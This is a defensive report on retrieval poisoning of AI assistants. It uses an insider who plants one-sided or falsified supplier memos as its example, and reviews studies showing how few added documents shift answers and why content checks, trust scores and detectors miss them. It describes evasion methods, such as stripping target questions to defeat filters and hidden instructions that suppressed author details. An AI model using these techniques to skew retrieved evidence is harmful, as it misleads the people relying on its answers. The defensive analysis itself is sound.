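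Smaller shares had smaller effects. In the supporting direction, the score was +0.115 at a share of 6.4%, +0.230 at 11.9% and +0.297 at 14.4%. In the opposing direction, it was −0.129 at the smallest share, then −0.197 and −0.234 as the share grew. Yang and colleagues note that the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero even at the smallest share. But the system scored +0.043 without an attack, which falls inside the interval around +0.115 (+0.014 to +0.215), so the smallest supporting share may have had little effect.

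At the highest dose, the seven added documents filled an average of 1.74 of the five places in the supporting direction and 1.42 in the opposing direction, whereas five passages in the study by Wu and Saxena filled more than four and a half. Each of Wu and Saxena's passages addressed one question, while the seven documents had to cover all five questions on a topic and compete with about 35 arguments written by people. An employee who writes generally about supplier B is closer to the seven-document case, and one who knows what the manager will ask is closer to Wu and Saxena's.

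It is worrying that the score could shift so much when fewer than two in five documents were added ones. One reason may be that many of the honest documents also argued a side, so one or two additions could tip an evenly split set. The prompt may also have contributed, because it required a direct answer in three to five sentences and told the model not to call the documents insufficient. A model allowed to point out that its evidence covered only one side might have done so.

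### Differences between models

Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the 18.9% share with four other models. The last column shows the difference between the two scores.

| Model | Added documents support | Added documents oppose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 |
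| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 |

All five models' answers shifted toward the documents' position, but Gemma's shifted only slightly when the documents opposed the proposal, with a confidence interval of −0.188 to 0.000. Missing answers don't explain the weak result, because even if all nine of Gemma's refused or blocked answers in that test had opposed the proposal, its score would have been only about −0.13.

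Gemma's answers may lean towards the proposals in these questions more than the other models' answers do, so that the opposing documents mostly cancelled out that tendency. A score for Gemma without added documents would settle this, but the paper doesn't give one. Taking the difference between the two scores largely removes such a tendency, and Gemma's difference is still the smallest, at 0.413. Gemma therefore does seem less responsive to the documents, but an operator shouldn't choose a model based on one result in one direction.

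### Effects on readers

Earlier researchers had noticed that an attacker could select true facts instead of inventing false ones. According to Yang and colleagues, the 2024 paper BadRAG includes a selective-fact attack that does this to influence the sentiment or stance of an answer. The attack depends on a trigger in the question. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that a trigger can be a group of related terms, such as words associated with a political party. The newer experiments need no trigger, so ordinary questions are enough to retrieve the one-sided documents.

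*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a shifted answer persuades people, which neither of the two main studies did. Of its 54 participants, all college students, half used an assistant with a clean document collection and half used one with altered documents. Each student asked about two topics, in three rounds per topic, and then gave an opinion. The researchers converted these opinions to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

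The average opinion on whether people should become vegetarian was 0.45 in the clean group and 0.61 in the group that received answers slanted in favour. The average on whether humans should colonise space was 0.76 in the clean group and 0.59 in the group that received answers slanted against. The slanted answers seem to have moved opinions by about a sixth of the scale, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 27 people.

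Gong and colleagues edited existing texts to strengthen one side and added wording that a program had optimised to raise their rank, so the experiment didn't test accurate documents. It shows that people can absorb the bias in an assistant's answers. The evidence that accurate documents can produce such answers comes from the other studies.

The measurements also show that answers vary even without an attack. On a scale from 0 for opposition to 2 for support, answers from one model varied by an average of 0.24 with no attack and 0.49 with one. An operator who saw only the second figure would overestimate the attack's effect by about a factor of two.

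### From public controversies to a supplier contract

Applying these results to an insider and a purchasing decision is an inference. Wu and Saxena assume an outsider on the open web, but the slot counting should also apply to an employee. It is less certain that the model would respond to the remaining evidence in the same way, because both main studies use contested public questions rather than purchasing decisions.

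A model's training data includes arguments for and against electronic voting, so the model could supply a missing one. The data doesn't include the defects in B's trial batch, so the effect could be stronger for private questions. But a model may detect that a supplier recommendation lacks information about quality, whereas a gap in a political argument is harder to recognise. The purchasing manager may also remember the trial batch.

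Language models wrote the added texts in both studies. Wu and Saxena cite earlier research in which retrievers tended to favour such texts, so a memo that the analyst wrote by hand might not rank as high. This difference matters less at a company whose employees write with AI tools.

Research on product advice offers some related evidence. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, lists earlier studies of how cognitive biases and deliberate manipulation affect what models recommend. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated shopping agent chose a sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases after a neutral question and in 28 of 40 after one slanted toward the sponsor. The slanted question led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none. A milder version that only mentioned the sponsor's incentive changed no choices.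 These rates can't be applied to one-sided memos, because the influence came through the question and not through documents, but they do show that the information an agent gathers can change its commercial recommendation.

The example company has little evidence on the subject, which makes it more exposed in that respect than the public collections. Only six of its eight honest documents argue a side, so a single memo for B would give a poisoning share of 1/7, or 14%. Two would give 25%, which is above the highest share that Yang and colleagues tested, and all five would give 45%. These shares can't be converted directly into a probability that the assistant will recommend B, because the effect also depends on which documents reach the top five.

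The company can get a better estimate by testing its own assistant on a separate copy of the corpus. A tester can add one accurate memo favoring B, then three, then five, and record which passages the model receives each time. The tester should ask the manager's question several times at each stage, since the answers will vary even when the documents don't change, and then repeat the test with memos favoring A. If one memo reverses the recommendation, the manager should read the underlying documents before relying on the recommendation.

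## Testing what content checks catch and what they miss

An operator who finds that three memos can reverse a recommendation will want to keep such memos out of the corpus. The usual tool is a content check, which admits or rejects a document based only on its text. Operators often use other tests for the same purpose, comparing the retrieved passages with one another or the answer with the passages.

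The table shows each check applied to two memos from the supplier illustration. The false memo gives supplier A's late-order rate as 40% instead of 4%. The one-sided memo gives the correct 4% and supplier B's lower price, but leaves out the defects in B's trial batch.

| Check | What it measures | Could it detect the false memo? | Could it detect the one-sided memo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction scanner | Wording that resembles a command to the model | No | No |
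| Toxicity scanner | Insults, threats and similar language | No | No |
| Perplexity filter | How predictable the words are | No | No |
| Duplicate removal | Whether the text repeats another document | Only if it closely copies one | Only if it closely copies one |
| Claim-by-claim fact-checking | Whether a reference source supports each sentence | Yes, if it can consult the delivery records | No |
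| Contradiction test | Whether two passages can both be true | Sometimes, if it also receives the correct figure | No |
| Clustering | Which passages have similar embeddings | Only if there are several similar memos | Only if there are several similar memos |
| Faithfulness score | Whether the answer follows from the passages | No | No |

### Scanners, perplexity and duplicates

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built a detector that looks for command-like wording, odd formatting, contradictions and passages unlike their neighbours. They tested it on short question-and-answer texts altered in four ways, with about 15 altered texts in each run of 100. The detector caught every text with an added instruction, 53% of those with an added contradiction and 20% of those with subtly false qualifiers. It caught none of the texts in which they had swapped one name or number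 for another, as the false memo does when it changes 4% to 40%.

The test had so few altered texts that the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%. It was also slightly unfair to the detector, because altered texts that the retriever never passed to the detector counted as misses. Still, the detector's accuracy in the swap test was 85%, the same as a program would get by labeling everything clean, so an operator who saw only the accuracy figure might buy a check that detects nothing.

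Toxicity scanners look for abusive language. Giri and colleagues point out that they miss misinformation in neutral, professional prose, which describes both memos.

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. For a text of n word-pieces,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(i) )

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to word-piece i after reading the ones before it. If every word-piece had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Strings that a program has optimised to attract a retriever often look like gibberish and score much higher, so the filter rejects anything above a threshold.

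Fluent false documents easily pass filters that flag unusual text. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter against seven attacks designed to produce a chosen wrong answer. The success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 60%, and the other six rates changed by no more than one percentage point. An honest parts list full of product codes could well have higher perplexity than either memo.

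Duplicate removal finds exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints and near-copies by comparing embeddings. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran such a filter on the original PoisonedRAG texts, each of which begins with the question it targets. The filter missed 68% of them, and 99% after the researchers deleted the question. An analyst who words five memos differently from one another would probably get them all past the filter.

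Near-duplicate removal can discard the correct document and keep the false one. Patil found that changing a figure barely moves a passage's embedding, so a filter would treat the correct and false versions as copies and couldn't use their similarity score to decide which to keep.

### Fact-checking each claim

Wu and Saxena tested fact-checking on their one-sided passages with WikiCheck, an automated service that checks one sentence at a time against a general knowledge base and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information to decide. They split honest and one-sided passages into sentences and compared the labels.

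| | Honest passages | One-sided, positive direction | One-sided, negative direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that WikiCheck could not decide | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Supported sentences, as a share of those it could decide | 63% | 73% | 79% |

WikiCheck would therefore support about 18 of every 100 sentences from honest passages and refute 11. For the negative one-sided passages, it would support about 25 and refute 7. A filter that rejected passages with many refuted sentences would reject the honest passages before the one-sided ones.

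The fact-checking service may have refuted some true sentences in the honest passages. Wu and Saxena explain that the service makes mistakes and that a sentence can be true in its passage but look false on its own. The one-sided passages probably did better because the model that wrote them had instructions to stay factual. A more accurate fact-checker would refute fewer honest sentences, but it would also support the one-sided ones, since they are true.

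The undecided sentences matter more to a company. Some, such as definitions and descriptions of method, made no checkable claim. Others depended on unpublished data or on details known only within one organisation, as does most of what employees write about suppliers. No encyclopedia or newspaper gives A's late-order rate, so an outside fact-checker would have to label both 4% and 40% as undecided.

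A program that compared the memo with the company's own delivery records would catch the 40% figure. This check works for figures that the company records somewhere the memo's author can't edit, but not for a judgement such as "A has become difficult to deal with" or an account of a factory visit that only one analyst made.

A fact-checker that uses the whole corpus as its reference can end up checking a claim against the same documents that made it. If the analyst has uploaded three memos that give the 40% figure, the fact-checker may retrieve them when it searches for evidence about A's deliveries and report that the figure is well supported. If an assistant's answer repeating the figure is saved to the corpus, it could look like a fourth source.

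Fact-checkers can learn errors from contaminated evidence. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) added five fluent but false sentences per claim to the evidence used to train a fact-checker. On a dataset with six grades of truth, where the additions made up 7.4% of the evidence, the checker's F1 score, which combines how many cases a system finds with how often it is right, fell by about half, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.14. On a dataset with three grades and 3.1% contamination, the score fell by only about 7%. The checker consulted clean evidence during the test, so the experiment doesn't directly reproduce the loop at the company.

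*Fact2Fiction* (2025) describes an attack on fact-checking systems that break a claim into smaller claims and look up evidence for each. The attack poisons that evidence, and its success rates were 8.9 to 21.2% higher than PoisonedRAG's against the same kind of system.

### Comparing passages with one another

A contradiction test typically uses a natural-language-inference model, which estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Given the false memo and an honest delivery report, the model could flag the conflict between 40% and 4%, but someone would still have to find out which figure was wrong.

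Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter that keeps the largest group of passages that don't contradict one another. It missed 94% of the PoisonedRAG texts and removed 46% of the honest passages. Five false texts that agree can form the largest group, in which case the filter keeps them and discards the honest passages that contradict them. Giri and colleagues found that a model they used to detect contradictions gave nearly the highest possible score to texts that were merely about different things, so a filter that relied on its scores would treat unrelated passages as contradictory.

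The one-sided memo contains no contradiction for a test to detect. Wu and Saxena tested a retrieval method called SMART that includes a contradiction model. When they added five one-sided passages, those passages filled about 21% of the retrieved places with SMART and more than 90% without a defence. SMART also avoids passages that resemble each other, which may account for most of this improvement. The answers still shifted by 80% in one direction and 105% in the other. Even without an attack, SMART found only 35% of the relevant honest passages, while ordinary retrieval found 64%.

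Clustering groups passages with similar embeddings and removes a suspicious group. It can work well when an attack uses many similar poisoned texts. Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG, which combines clustering with further checks by a language model, cut the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 5%.

Its clustering stage relies on PoisonedRAG inserting five similar texts per question. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the published code for that stage on the top five passages, the attacker's texts filled all five places for 86 of 100 questions. For 84 questions, the filter removed every passage, leaving the model no evidence. That prevents a false answer, but it would not help the purchasing manager choose a supplier.

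More varied falsehoods are harder to cluster. RAGDefender, another clustering filter, had a reported detection accuracy of 94%, but caught only 27 to 38% of the false sentences in experiments by Qazi and colleagues. Their own filter caught 70 to 86%. However, it always discards ten of the twenty passages it receives, so discarding ten at random would catch about half.

In the supplier illustration, the analyst's additions left the model with four memos favoring B and a timetable. A filter that removes the smaller of two clusters would probably remove the timetable. One that removes the larger would catch the memos, but in another case it might remove four honest reports about A's deliveries. Yang and colleagues note that grouping by meaning is not the same as grouping by stance. Memos for and against supplier B discuss the same prices, deliveries and defects, so their embeddings can lie close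 together.

### Faithfulness scores

Operators often monitor an assistant with a faithfulness score, which measures the answer after the documents have already reached the model. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) gives a common definition:

faithfulness = claims in the answer that follow from the retrieved passages / all claims in the answer

If the assistant recommends B with four claims, all taken from the one-sided memo, the score is 4/4, or 1. It would also be 1 if all four came from the false memo. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) acknowledges that its faithfulness test can miss errors that incorrect passages consistently support.

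Some versions of the score are even less informative. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers scored between 0.893 and 0.902 when the model received passages and 0.978 when it received none, because the software counted claims that contradicted the passages and there were no passages to contradict in the second case.

A related measure, context recall, comes closer to detecting an omission. Someone writes a reference answer, and the software calculates the share of that answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. If the reference answer included B's defects, the measure would fall when the memos displaced the defect report. But whoever wrote the reference answer would already need to know about the defects, and few companies will have a reference answer for a decision they haven't made yet.

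### Why a verdict on each document can't settle the question

Suppose two companies hold the same one-sided memo favoring supplier B. At the first company, the assistant also retrieves the defect report, supplier A's quality audit and an estimate of the cost of switching. At the second, it retrieves four more memos favoring B. Only the manager at the first company gets a fair picture, although the memo is the same.

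A check that reads only the memo has to produce the same result at both companies. It fails the second company if it admits the memo, and deprives the first of legitimate evidence if it rejects it. A more accurate check can't fix this, because the memo doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two cases. The one-sidedness that matters to the manager is a property of the set of documents the model receives.

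Even false texts do less damage when more of the surrounding documents give the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues ran the basic PoisonedRAG attack on a standard collection and on two versions with more correct texts added. The attack succeeded 62% of the time on the original collection, 11% with a medium number of additions and 3% with a large number. The added texts protected the answers far more than the perplexity filter had.

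Research on misleading news also suggests that finding an omission requires comparing a text with other material. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) looks for the missing fact by comparing an article with related material. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that models often overlooked misleading omissions in news previews because they failed to compare the preview with the full context. A company would likewise have to compare the one-sided memo with other evidence about B to find what the memo leaves out.

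Contradiction tests and clustering measure whether several documents are compatible or similar, and five accurate memos favoring B can be both. A check limited to the five retrieved passages also can't find a defect report that ranked seventh.

### Could a classifier flag slanted writing?

An operator could try to train a classifier to recognise slanted documents by their style, which might include loaded words, a confident recommendation or a lack of counterarguments. The classifier would probably identify some advocacy correctly, and Wu and Saxena's polarization score shows that embeddings contain some information about which side a passage takes.

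A classifier that reads only the text can't distinguish a memo by an analyst with a secret job offer from an identical one by a sincere colleague, so it has to admit both or flag both. A frank complaint from the warehouse about A's deliveries may be the most slanted document in the corpus. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) found that genuine news also leaves things out, particularly by simplifying complex issues.

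The classifier would also miss some of the writers it is meant to catch. The memo about A's late orders, for example, could be a plain table of accurate figures with no recommendation. In Wu and Saxena's experiment, for 13 to 18% of the passages written to be one-sided, at least one honest passage on the same question leaned as far or further. Those honest passages came from Wikipedia, where editors aim for neutrality. A company's proposals, complaints and sales reports would include honest writing with a stronger slant, making it harder for a classifier to separate honest documents from deliberately one-sided ones.

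A stance classifier can still help if the operator uses it to choose a balanced set of passages instead of blocking documents.

### Why published detection rates can mislead

Vendors and researchers often report detection rates well above those in the experiments described here. In an October 2026 preprint, Kumar and Sahaym investigated how much those rates depend on the poisoned texts used in the tests. PoisonedRAG's software puts the target question, word for word, at the start of each text it inserts, which makes the texts easy to detect. A rule that only looked for the question in the document caught all the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of unpoisoned passages.

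The researchers then deleted only the question. The retriever still found 93% of the shortened texts, but the same rule now missed 88% of them. RAGuard, a published filter that examines how predictable a document's parts are and how closely the document matches the question, missed 76.3%, up from 19.1%. Its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%. An insider's memo is unlikely to open with the manager's exact question, so the higher miss rates are more relevant.

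They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used poisoned texts that contained the target question, and five used texts with another clue, such as repetition or unusual length. For six, the published material didn't show how the researchers built the texts. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice, so readers can't tell how many honest documents it would block.

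Researchers often summarise a filter by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random honest one. AUROC measures ranking, but an operator also has to set a threshold for admitting documents. In the preprint, Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector on poisoned medical texts that they had lengthened with meaningless filler. Its AUROC stayed high, at 0.953, but at its chosen threshold it missed 98.6% of the texts. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives would have reduced the misses to 32%.

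RAGuard's figures come from the researchers' own reimplementation, and each test used only 40 questions. They admit that an earlier draft had a serious error in their version of another filter, so similar mistakes are possible. Their collections held between 21,000 and 34,000 documents, which is small for this field but close to the example company's 20,000. The experiments test neither memo. Kumar and Sahaym exclude fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources, and they note that a rule applied to each document can't deal with a set of documents that are each harmless on their own.

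### Ten slanted documents among 10,000

If slanted documents were rare, most of the documents flagged by even a good detector would be false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the example company's 10,000 uploads a year are deliberately slanted, and that a classifier detects 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. These rates are illustrative, and 80% is generous for accurate one-sided documents.

| | Flagged | Admitted | Total |
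|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately slanted | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 508 | about 9,492 | 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 64 would be correct. If the company blocked every flagged document, it would lose about 500 honest ones to stop eight. It could instead review about ten a week. That workload is manageable, but a reviewer who has cleared 60 honest documents in a row may not look closely at the next memo. The reviewer would also need to know the author's motive to tell the analyst's memo from a sincere one.

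Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than raising detection. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the company would get about 100 false alarms, and 7% of all alarms would be correct. At 0.1%, it would get about 10 false alarms, and 44% of all alarms would be correct, provided that the classifier still caught eight of the ten documents. A stricter threshold usually catches fewer. At the rates Kumar and Sahaym measured for RAGuard after removing the clue, the company would catch about two of the ten documents and get roughly 600 false alarms. This comparison is rough because they measured those rates on false texts among retrieved passages.

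The operator can also raise the share of alarms that are correct by checking fewer documents. Suppose 200 of the year's uploads concern the supplier contract, and five of them are deliberately slanted. If the original classifier checked only those 200, it would flag four of the slanted documents and about ten others. Someone who knows the contract could read all 14 in a day.

### What the checks are still good for

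Instruction scanners are worth running on every upload and edit, even though they address a different threat from the two memos. Hidden commands made Eve's false report work in Copilot, and Giri and colleagues' detector caught every instruction they added. A perplexity filter can stop garbled or machine-optimised text, but the operator should first measure how many honest documents it rejects. Duplicate removal prevents copies of one report from taking several of the five places, but a person should choose which version to keep.

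Comparing figures with the company's own records is the most useful defence here against an insider's plausible falsehood. The operator could start with the figures that decide contracts, such as late orders, prices and defect rates, and check them against the delivery or finance system. A contradiction test can also show the manager both figures and who wrote them, but it shouldn't delete either document automatically. Clustering can alert a reviewer to five similar memos that arrived in the same week.

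Faithfulness scores are still useful for finding claims the model invented. If the assistant states that B has never missed a delivery and no passage mentions it, a low score will be a warning to the manager.

An operator choosing any of these products should ask the vendor for its miss rate and false-positive rate at the same threshold, then test the product on the company's own documents. The test set should include altered figures, accurate one-sided memos and plenty of honest advocacy. If the product can't distinguish the one-sided memos from the honest advocacy, the operator shouldn't let it block documents for being slanted.

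## Recording where each document came from

When a content check can't distinguish the analyst's memo from a sincere colleague's, an operator can check the document's provenance, which is the record of who wrote, changed, approved and supplied it, and when. Provenance doesn't guarantee that a memo is true or fair, but the purchasing manager can use it to see that one analyst wrote four of the five passages behind a recommendation, and the assistant can use it to limit how many retrieved passages come from one person's documents.

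### What to record

The example company could keep eight fields for each document. The entries in the last column are illustrative.

| Field | Where the value comes from | Entry for a memo favouring supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The account that signed in to write or upload it | A purchasing analyst |
| Owner, who must keep it correct | The staff directory | The head of purchasing |
| Approver | The approver's own sign-in | None |
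| Original source | The connector, or a statement by the uploader | B's quotation and A's delivery records |
| Declared interest | The company's register of interests | None declared |
| Version history | The storage system | The analyst edited the delivery figures on 3 June |
| Cryptographic hash | Software that reads the file | A code that matches the version of 3 June |
| Expiry date | A rule for each type of document | 31 December, when B's price offer ends |

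The upload service should take the author's name from the identity provider, the system that checks passwords and confirms who each user is when employees sign in. The upload form shouldn't ask the analyst for it. Office files also carry an "author" property, but anyone can retype it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls provenance information of this kind "non-secure" because people can easily edit it. Kumar and Sahaym's poisoning detector likewise ties each document to an identity that the identity provider has confirmed and ignores anything the document contains about itself.

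Software can't fill in every field. A connector can record that a brochure came from supplier B's portal, but if the analyst pastes B's figures into a memo, only the analyst knows their source. The system should store what the analyst says about the source as a dated statement by a named person, separate from the facts it has recorded itself. The declared interest also depends on the analyst's word. An analyst who hides a job offer from B will appear in the register with no interests, so the manager should see "none declared" rather than "none".

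The cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's exact contents. If someone changes supplier A's late-order rate from 4% to 40%, the hash changes completely, although the same edit would barely change the passage's embedding. Suppose the quality manager approves last year's review of A's deliveries. If the system attaches the approval to the hash, an edited version loses it, whereas an approval attached to the file's name would remain after a change by any of the 200 people who can edit purchasing files.

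Finally, the software that cuts documents into passages has to copy a link to the document's record onto each passage. Otherwise the retriever will return passages with no listed author, however good the records are.

### What a signature proves

An operator can protect these records with digital signatures. The signer's software combines the document's hash with a private key, a secret number that belongs to the signer. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed this exact text. Managing keys for 3,000 employees is awkward, and attackers have reason to steal old ones. According to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), sigstore, a system programmers use to sign software, distributes public keys through short-lived certificates tied to a person's identity and keeps a public log of them.

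A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the signed information and identifies the key that signed it, but it doesn't certify that the information is true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. A signature on the one-sided memo would show that the analyst's account signed those words, but not that the memo leaves out the defects in B's trial batch, or why.

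Government agencies recommend digital signatures and provenance records. On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on securing the data that AI systems use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The NSA's summary lists provenance tracking, trusted infrastructure and digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions. The edition on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website (2025) adds encryption and secure storage.

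The guidance covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, meaning gradual changes in the data a system receives. An operator should follow it because its measures keep outsiders out and make edits traceable, but an accurate but one-sided memo written by an authorised employee and never altered would pass all of them.

Documents from outside the company may arrive with signatures of their own. An industry coalition called C2PA publishes a standard for "content credentials", which are signed statements about a file's origin and edits. A photograph of a defective part, for example, could carry a signed record of the camera that took it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the standard: that software can detect tampering with the credentials, and that it can detect changes to certain parts of the file.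 Credentials are optional, and screenshots and most upload routes remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing credential is therefore no reason to distrust the photograph.

### TriShieldRAG and the trusted insider

With provenance records in place, an operator may want the assistant to favour trusted sources. TriShieldRAG, the defence that Mohanty and colleagues built and tested, does this in the second of three stages. Before it, a filter screens individual documents. After it, three language models answer the question and vote. The middle stage gives each retrieved document a score:

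trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. Provenance is 1.0 for a source on the operator's trusted list, 0.5 for an unknown source and 0.1 for a source labelled as poisoned. Consistency is the share of the document's words that also occur in the other retrieved documents. Relevance is the retriever's own score, and it has the smallest weight because an attacker can raise it most easily. The system drops any document that scores below 0.35.

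A document from a trusted source scores at least 0.45 even when its consistency and relevance scores are zero, so this stage can't drop it. The researchers present this as a guarantee for honest documents, provided that no attacker fakes the source label, but an insider doesn't need to fake one. If the example company puts its employees on the trusted list, all 3,000 can add documents that the trust score can't remove. If it leaves them off, every employee's document gets the same 0.5 for provenance, which then doesn't help distinguish the false memo from the quality team's report.

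Suppose the company does trust its employees, and that a newly hired outside inspector wrote the report on the defects in B's trial batch. With illustrative values for consistency and relevance, the scores would be:

| Document | Provenance | Consistency | Relevance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's one-sided memo | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Analyst's false memo | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
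| Inspector's report on B's defects | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The inspector's report ranks last partly because it is the only document about defects and so shares fewer words with the others. It would pass the 0.35 cut-off, but if the three models disagreed, the system would discard the least trusted third of the documents, starting with this report, then search again and hold one more vote.

In the first test, TriShieldRAG cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1% over 100 questions. The trust score contributed almost nothing to this result, because the initial filter had already removed the poisoned texts for 99 of the 100 questions. The filter detected them by the copy of the target question that they contained.

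The researchers then left out the question and gave the same texts ordinary titles, and the filter missed all 500. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with TriShieldRAG running and 56% of the time with no defence. On a second collection, the figures were 85% and 86%, so the defence gave no measurable protection on either collection. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval-augmented assistants, finds that defences that appear successful routinely fail once attackers adapt to them.

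The trust score failed even though the experiment gave it information that no company would have. Every poisoned text was labeled as poisoned, which lowered its provenance score to 0.1. Ordinary documents got 0.5, so they began with a trust score 0.18 higher. Mohanty and colleagues call this unrealistic, since an operator who could label the poisoned documents would delete them.

Consistency cancelled out that lead, because texts written to support the same false answer share many words and so make one another look consistent. In the first collection, poisoned texts began to score higher on consistency than honest ones once they made up about 21% of the retrieved passages. In two other collections, this happened at 25% and 56%. When four of the five passages were poisoned, a poisoned text had the highest trust score for 32% of the questions in the first collection, despite its label. The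 analyst's memos about late deliveries and prices would probably make one another look consistent in the same way.

The vote didn't help either. The three models came from different companies, but all were given the same passages. Their average agreement, on a scale where 1 is unanimous, was 0.94 with no poisoned passages and 0.96 with five, and with five the attack succeeded 99% of the time. A purchasing manager who gets "supplier B" from all three models has learned little if all three were given the analyst's memos.

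The system also discarded an honest document for 11 of the 100 questions when no attack was under way, because of small differences in wording between the models. TriShieldRAG is among the defences for which Kumar and Sahaym found no published false-positive rate.

### Comparing figures across sources

Patil's RAGShield is unrelated to TriShieldRAG. It also checks signatures first, but an insider can sign a false figure, so it then checks the figures themselves. It finds each amount or percentage in a document, works out what it refers to, and compares it with a register of figures from other sources. It treats a new figure as suspicious if it conflicts with even one trusted source.

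Suppose the example company's delivery system, the quality team's scorecard and the finance department's penalty records all give A's late-order rate as 4%. A signed memo that gives 40% would contradict all three, so RAGShield would flag it and give the model a passage with the 4% figure instead.

The system also keeps a calendar of when official figures normally change. US tax amounts, for example, change each January, so a new value in June is suspect no matter who signed it. A company could run the same kind of check on its version histories. Nobody should need to change last year's late-order rate long after the year has closed, so an alert about such an edit would catch even an insider who had permission to open the file.

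Patil tested RAGShield with 430 altered figures in 2,742 passages from five publications of the US Internal Revenue Service. None got through, while 82% got past a check that compared embeddings. The attacks used only figures that already appeared in at least two passages, so the register always had something to compare them with. It would have nothing to compare with a figure that appears in only one memo.

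When Patil assumed an attacker who knew the design, the software missed 43 of 139 altered figures (31%), in every case because it failed to recognise the figure in the text. The reported false-positive rate of zero isn't very reassuring, because the 100 honest passages in that test contained no government figures, so the software never ran the comparison.

The method also requires most of the sources for a figure to be correct. It can tolerate one wrong source out of three, or two out of five. An operator must therefore decide what counts as a separate source. Patil defines two sources as independent if the figure reached them through different publication channels, such as an agency's own notice and the US government's official journal. The test used a looser definition that also counted different sections of the publications as separate sources, although they all came from the same agency.

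Even the stricter definition protects only against tampering. The scorecard and the penalty records probably both take their 4% from the delivery system. If someone alters the scorecard, comparing it with the penalty records will reveal the change. But if the delivery system is wrong, all three will show the same wrong figure, so they count as a single origin when checking whether 4% is correct.

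### Uses that still work against an insider

Trust scores fail against an insider because they rate a document as more believable when its uploader has a good record. Provenance is more useful when the assistant uses it the same way for every uploader, without judging who is honest.

The simplest use of these records is to show the author, the declared interest and the original source beside each passage used in the answer. In the Copilot experiment, the sales director knew whom to ask because the answer named both authors. Even if the analyst has hidden the job offer, the manager will notice the same name beside four of the five passages. The assistant's software should print these details straight from the records. If the language model writes them, an instruction hidden in a document can suppress them, as one version of the false sales report did.

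A cap applies even if the manager notices nothing. Suppose the assistant accepts at most two passages by the same author for each question. The retriever goes down its ranking, skips the analyst's third memo and continues until it has five passages. The table applies this rule to the ranking from the earlier illustration, assuming that other people wrote the remaining documents. The letter in brackets shows which supplier the document favours.

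| Place | No cap | Two per author | Two per author, memos divided between two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memo 1 (B) | Memo 1 (B) | Memo 1 (B) |
| 2 | Memo 2 (B) | Memo 2 (B) | Memo 2 (B) |
| 3 | Memo 3 (B) | Timetable (neither) | Memo 3 (B) |
| 4 | Timetable (neither) | A's delivery record (B) | Timetable (neither) |
| 5 | Memo 4 (B) | Defects in B's trial batch (A) | Memo 4 (B) |

The cap stops the analyst from filling the context, and the model receives the defect report, but the passages still favour B by three to one. A cap of one per author would replace the second memo with B's price quotation and leave the same balance, because the cap doesn't limit how many passages favour one side.

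Mohanty and colleagues suggest limiting how many passages come from one source, but they have not tested this, and even two passages can do a lot of damage. In their tests, the attack succeeded on 13% of questions when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, 42% with two, 81% with four and 99% with five. If those rates held under a cap of two, it would roughly halve the success rate of an insider who could otherwise fill four places. However, the tests used short factual questions, which are a poor guide to a decision about suppliers. The closest evidence on accurate one-sided documents comes from Yang and colleagues, whose added documents took fewer than two of the five places on average and still changed the answers substantially.

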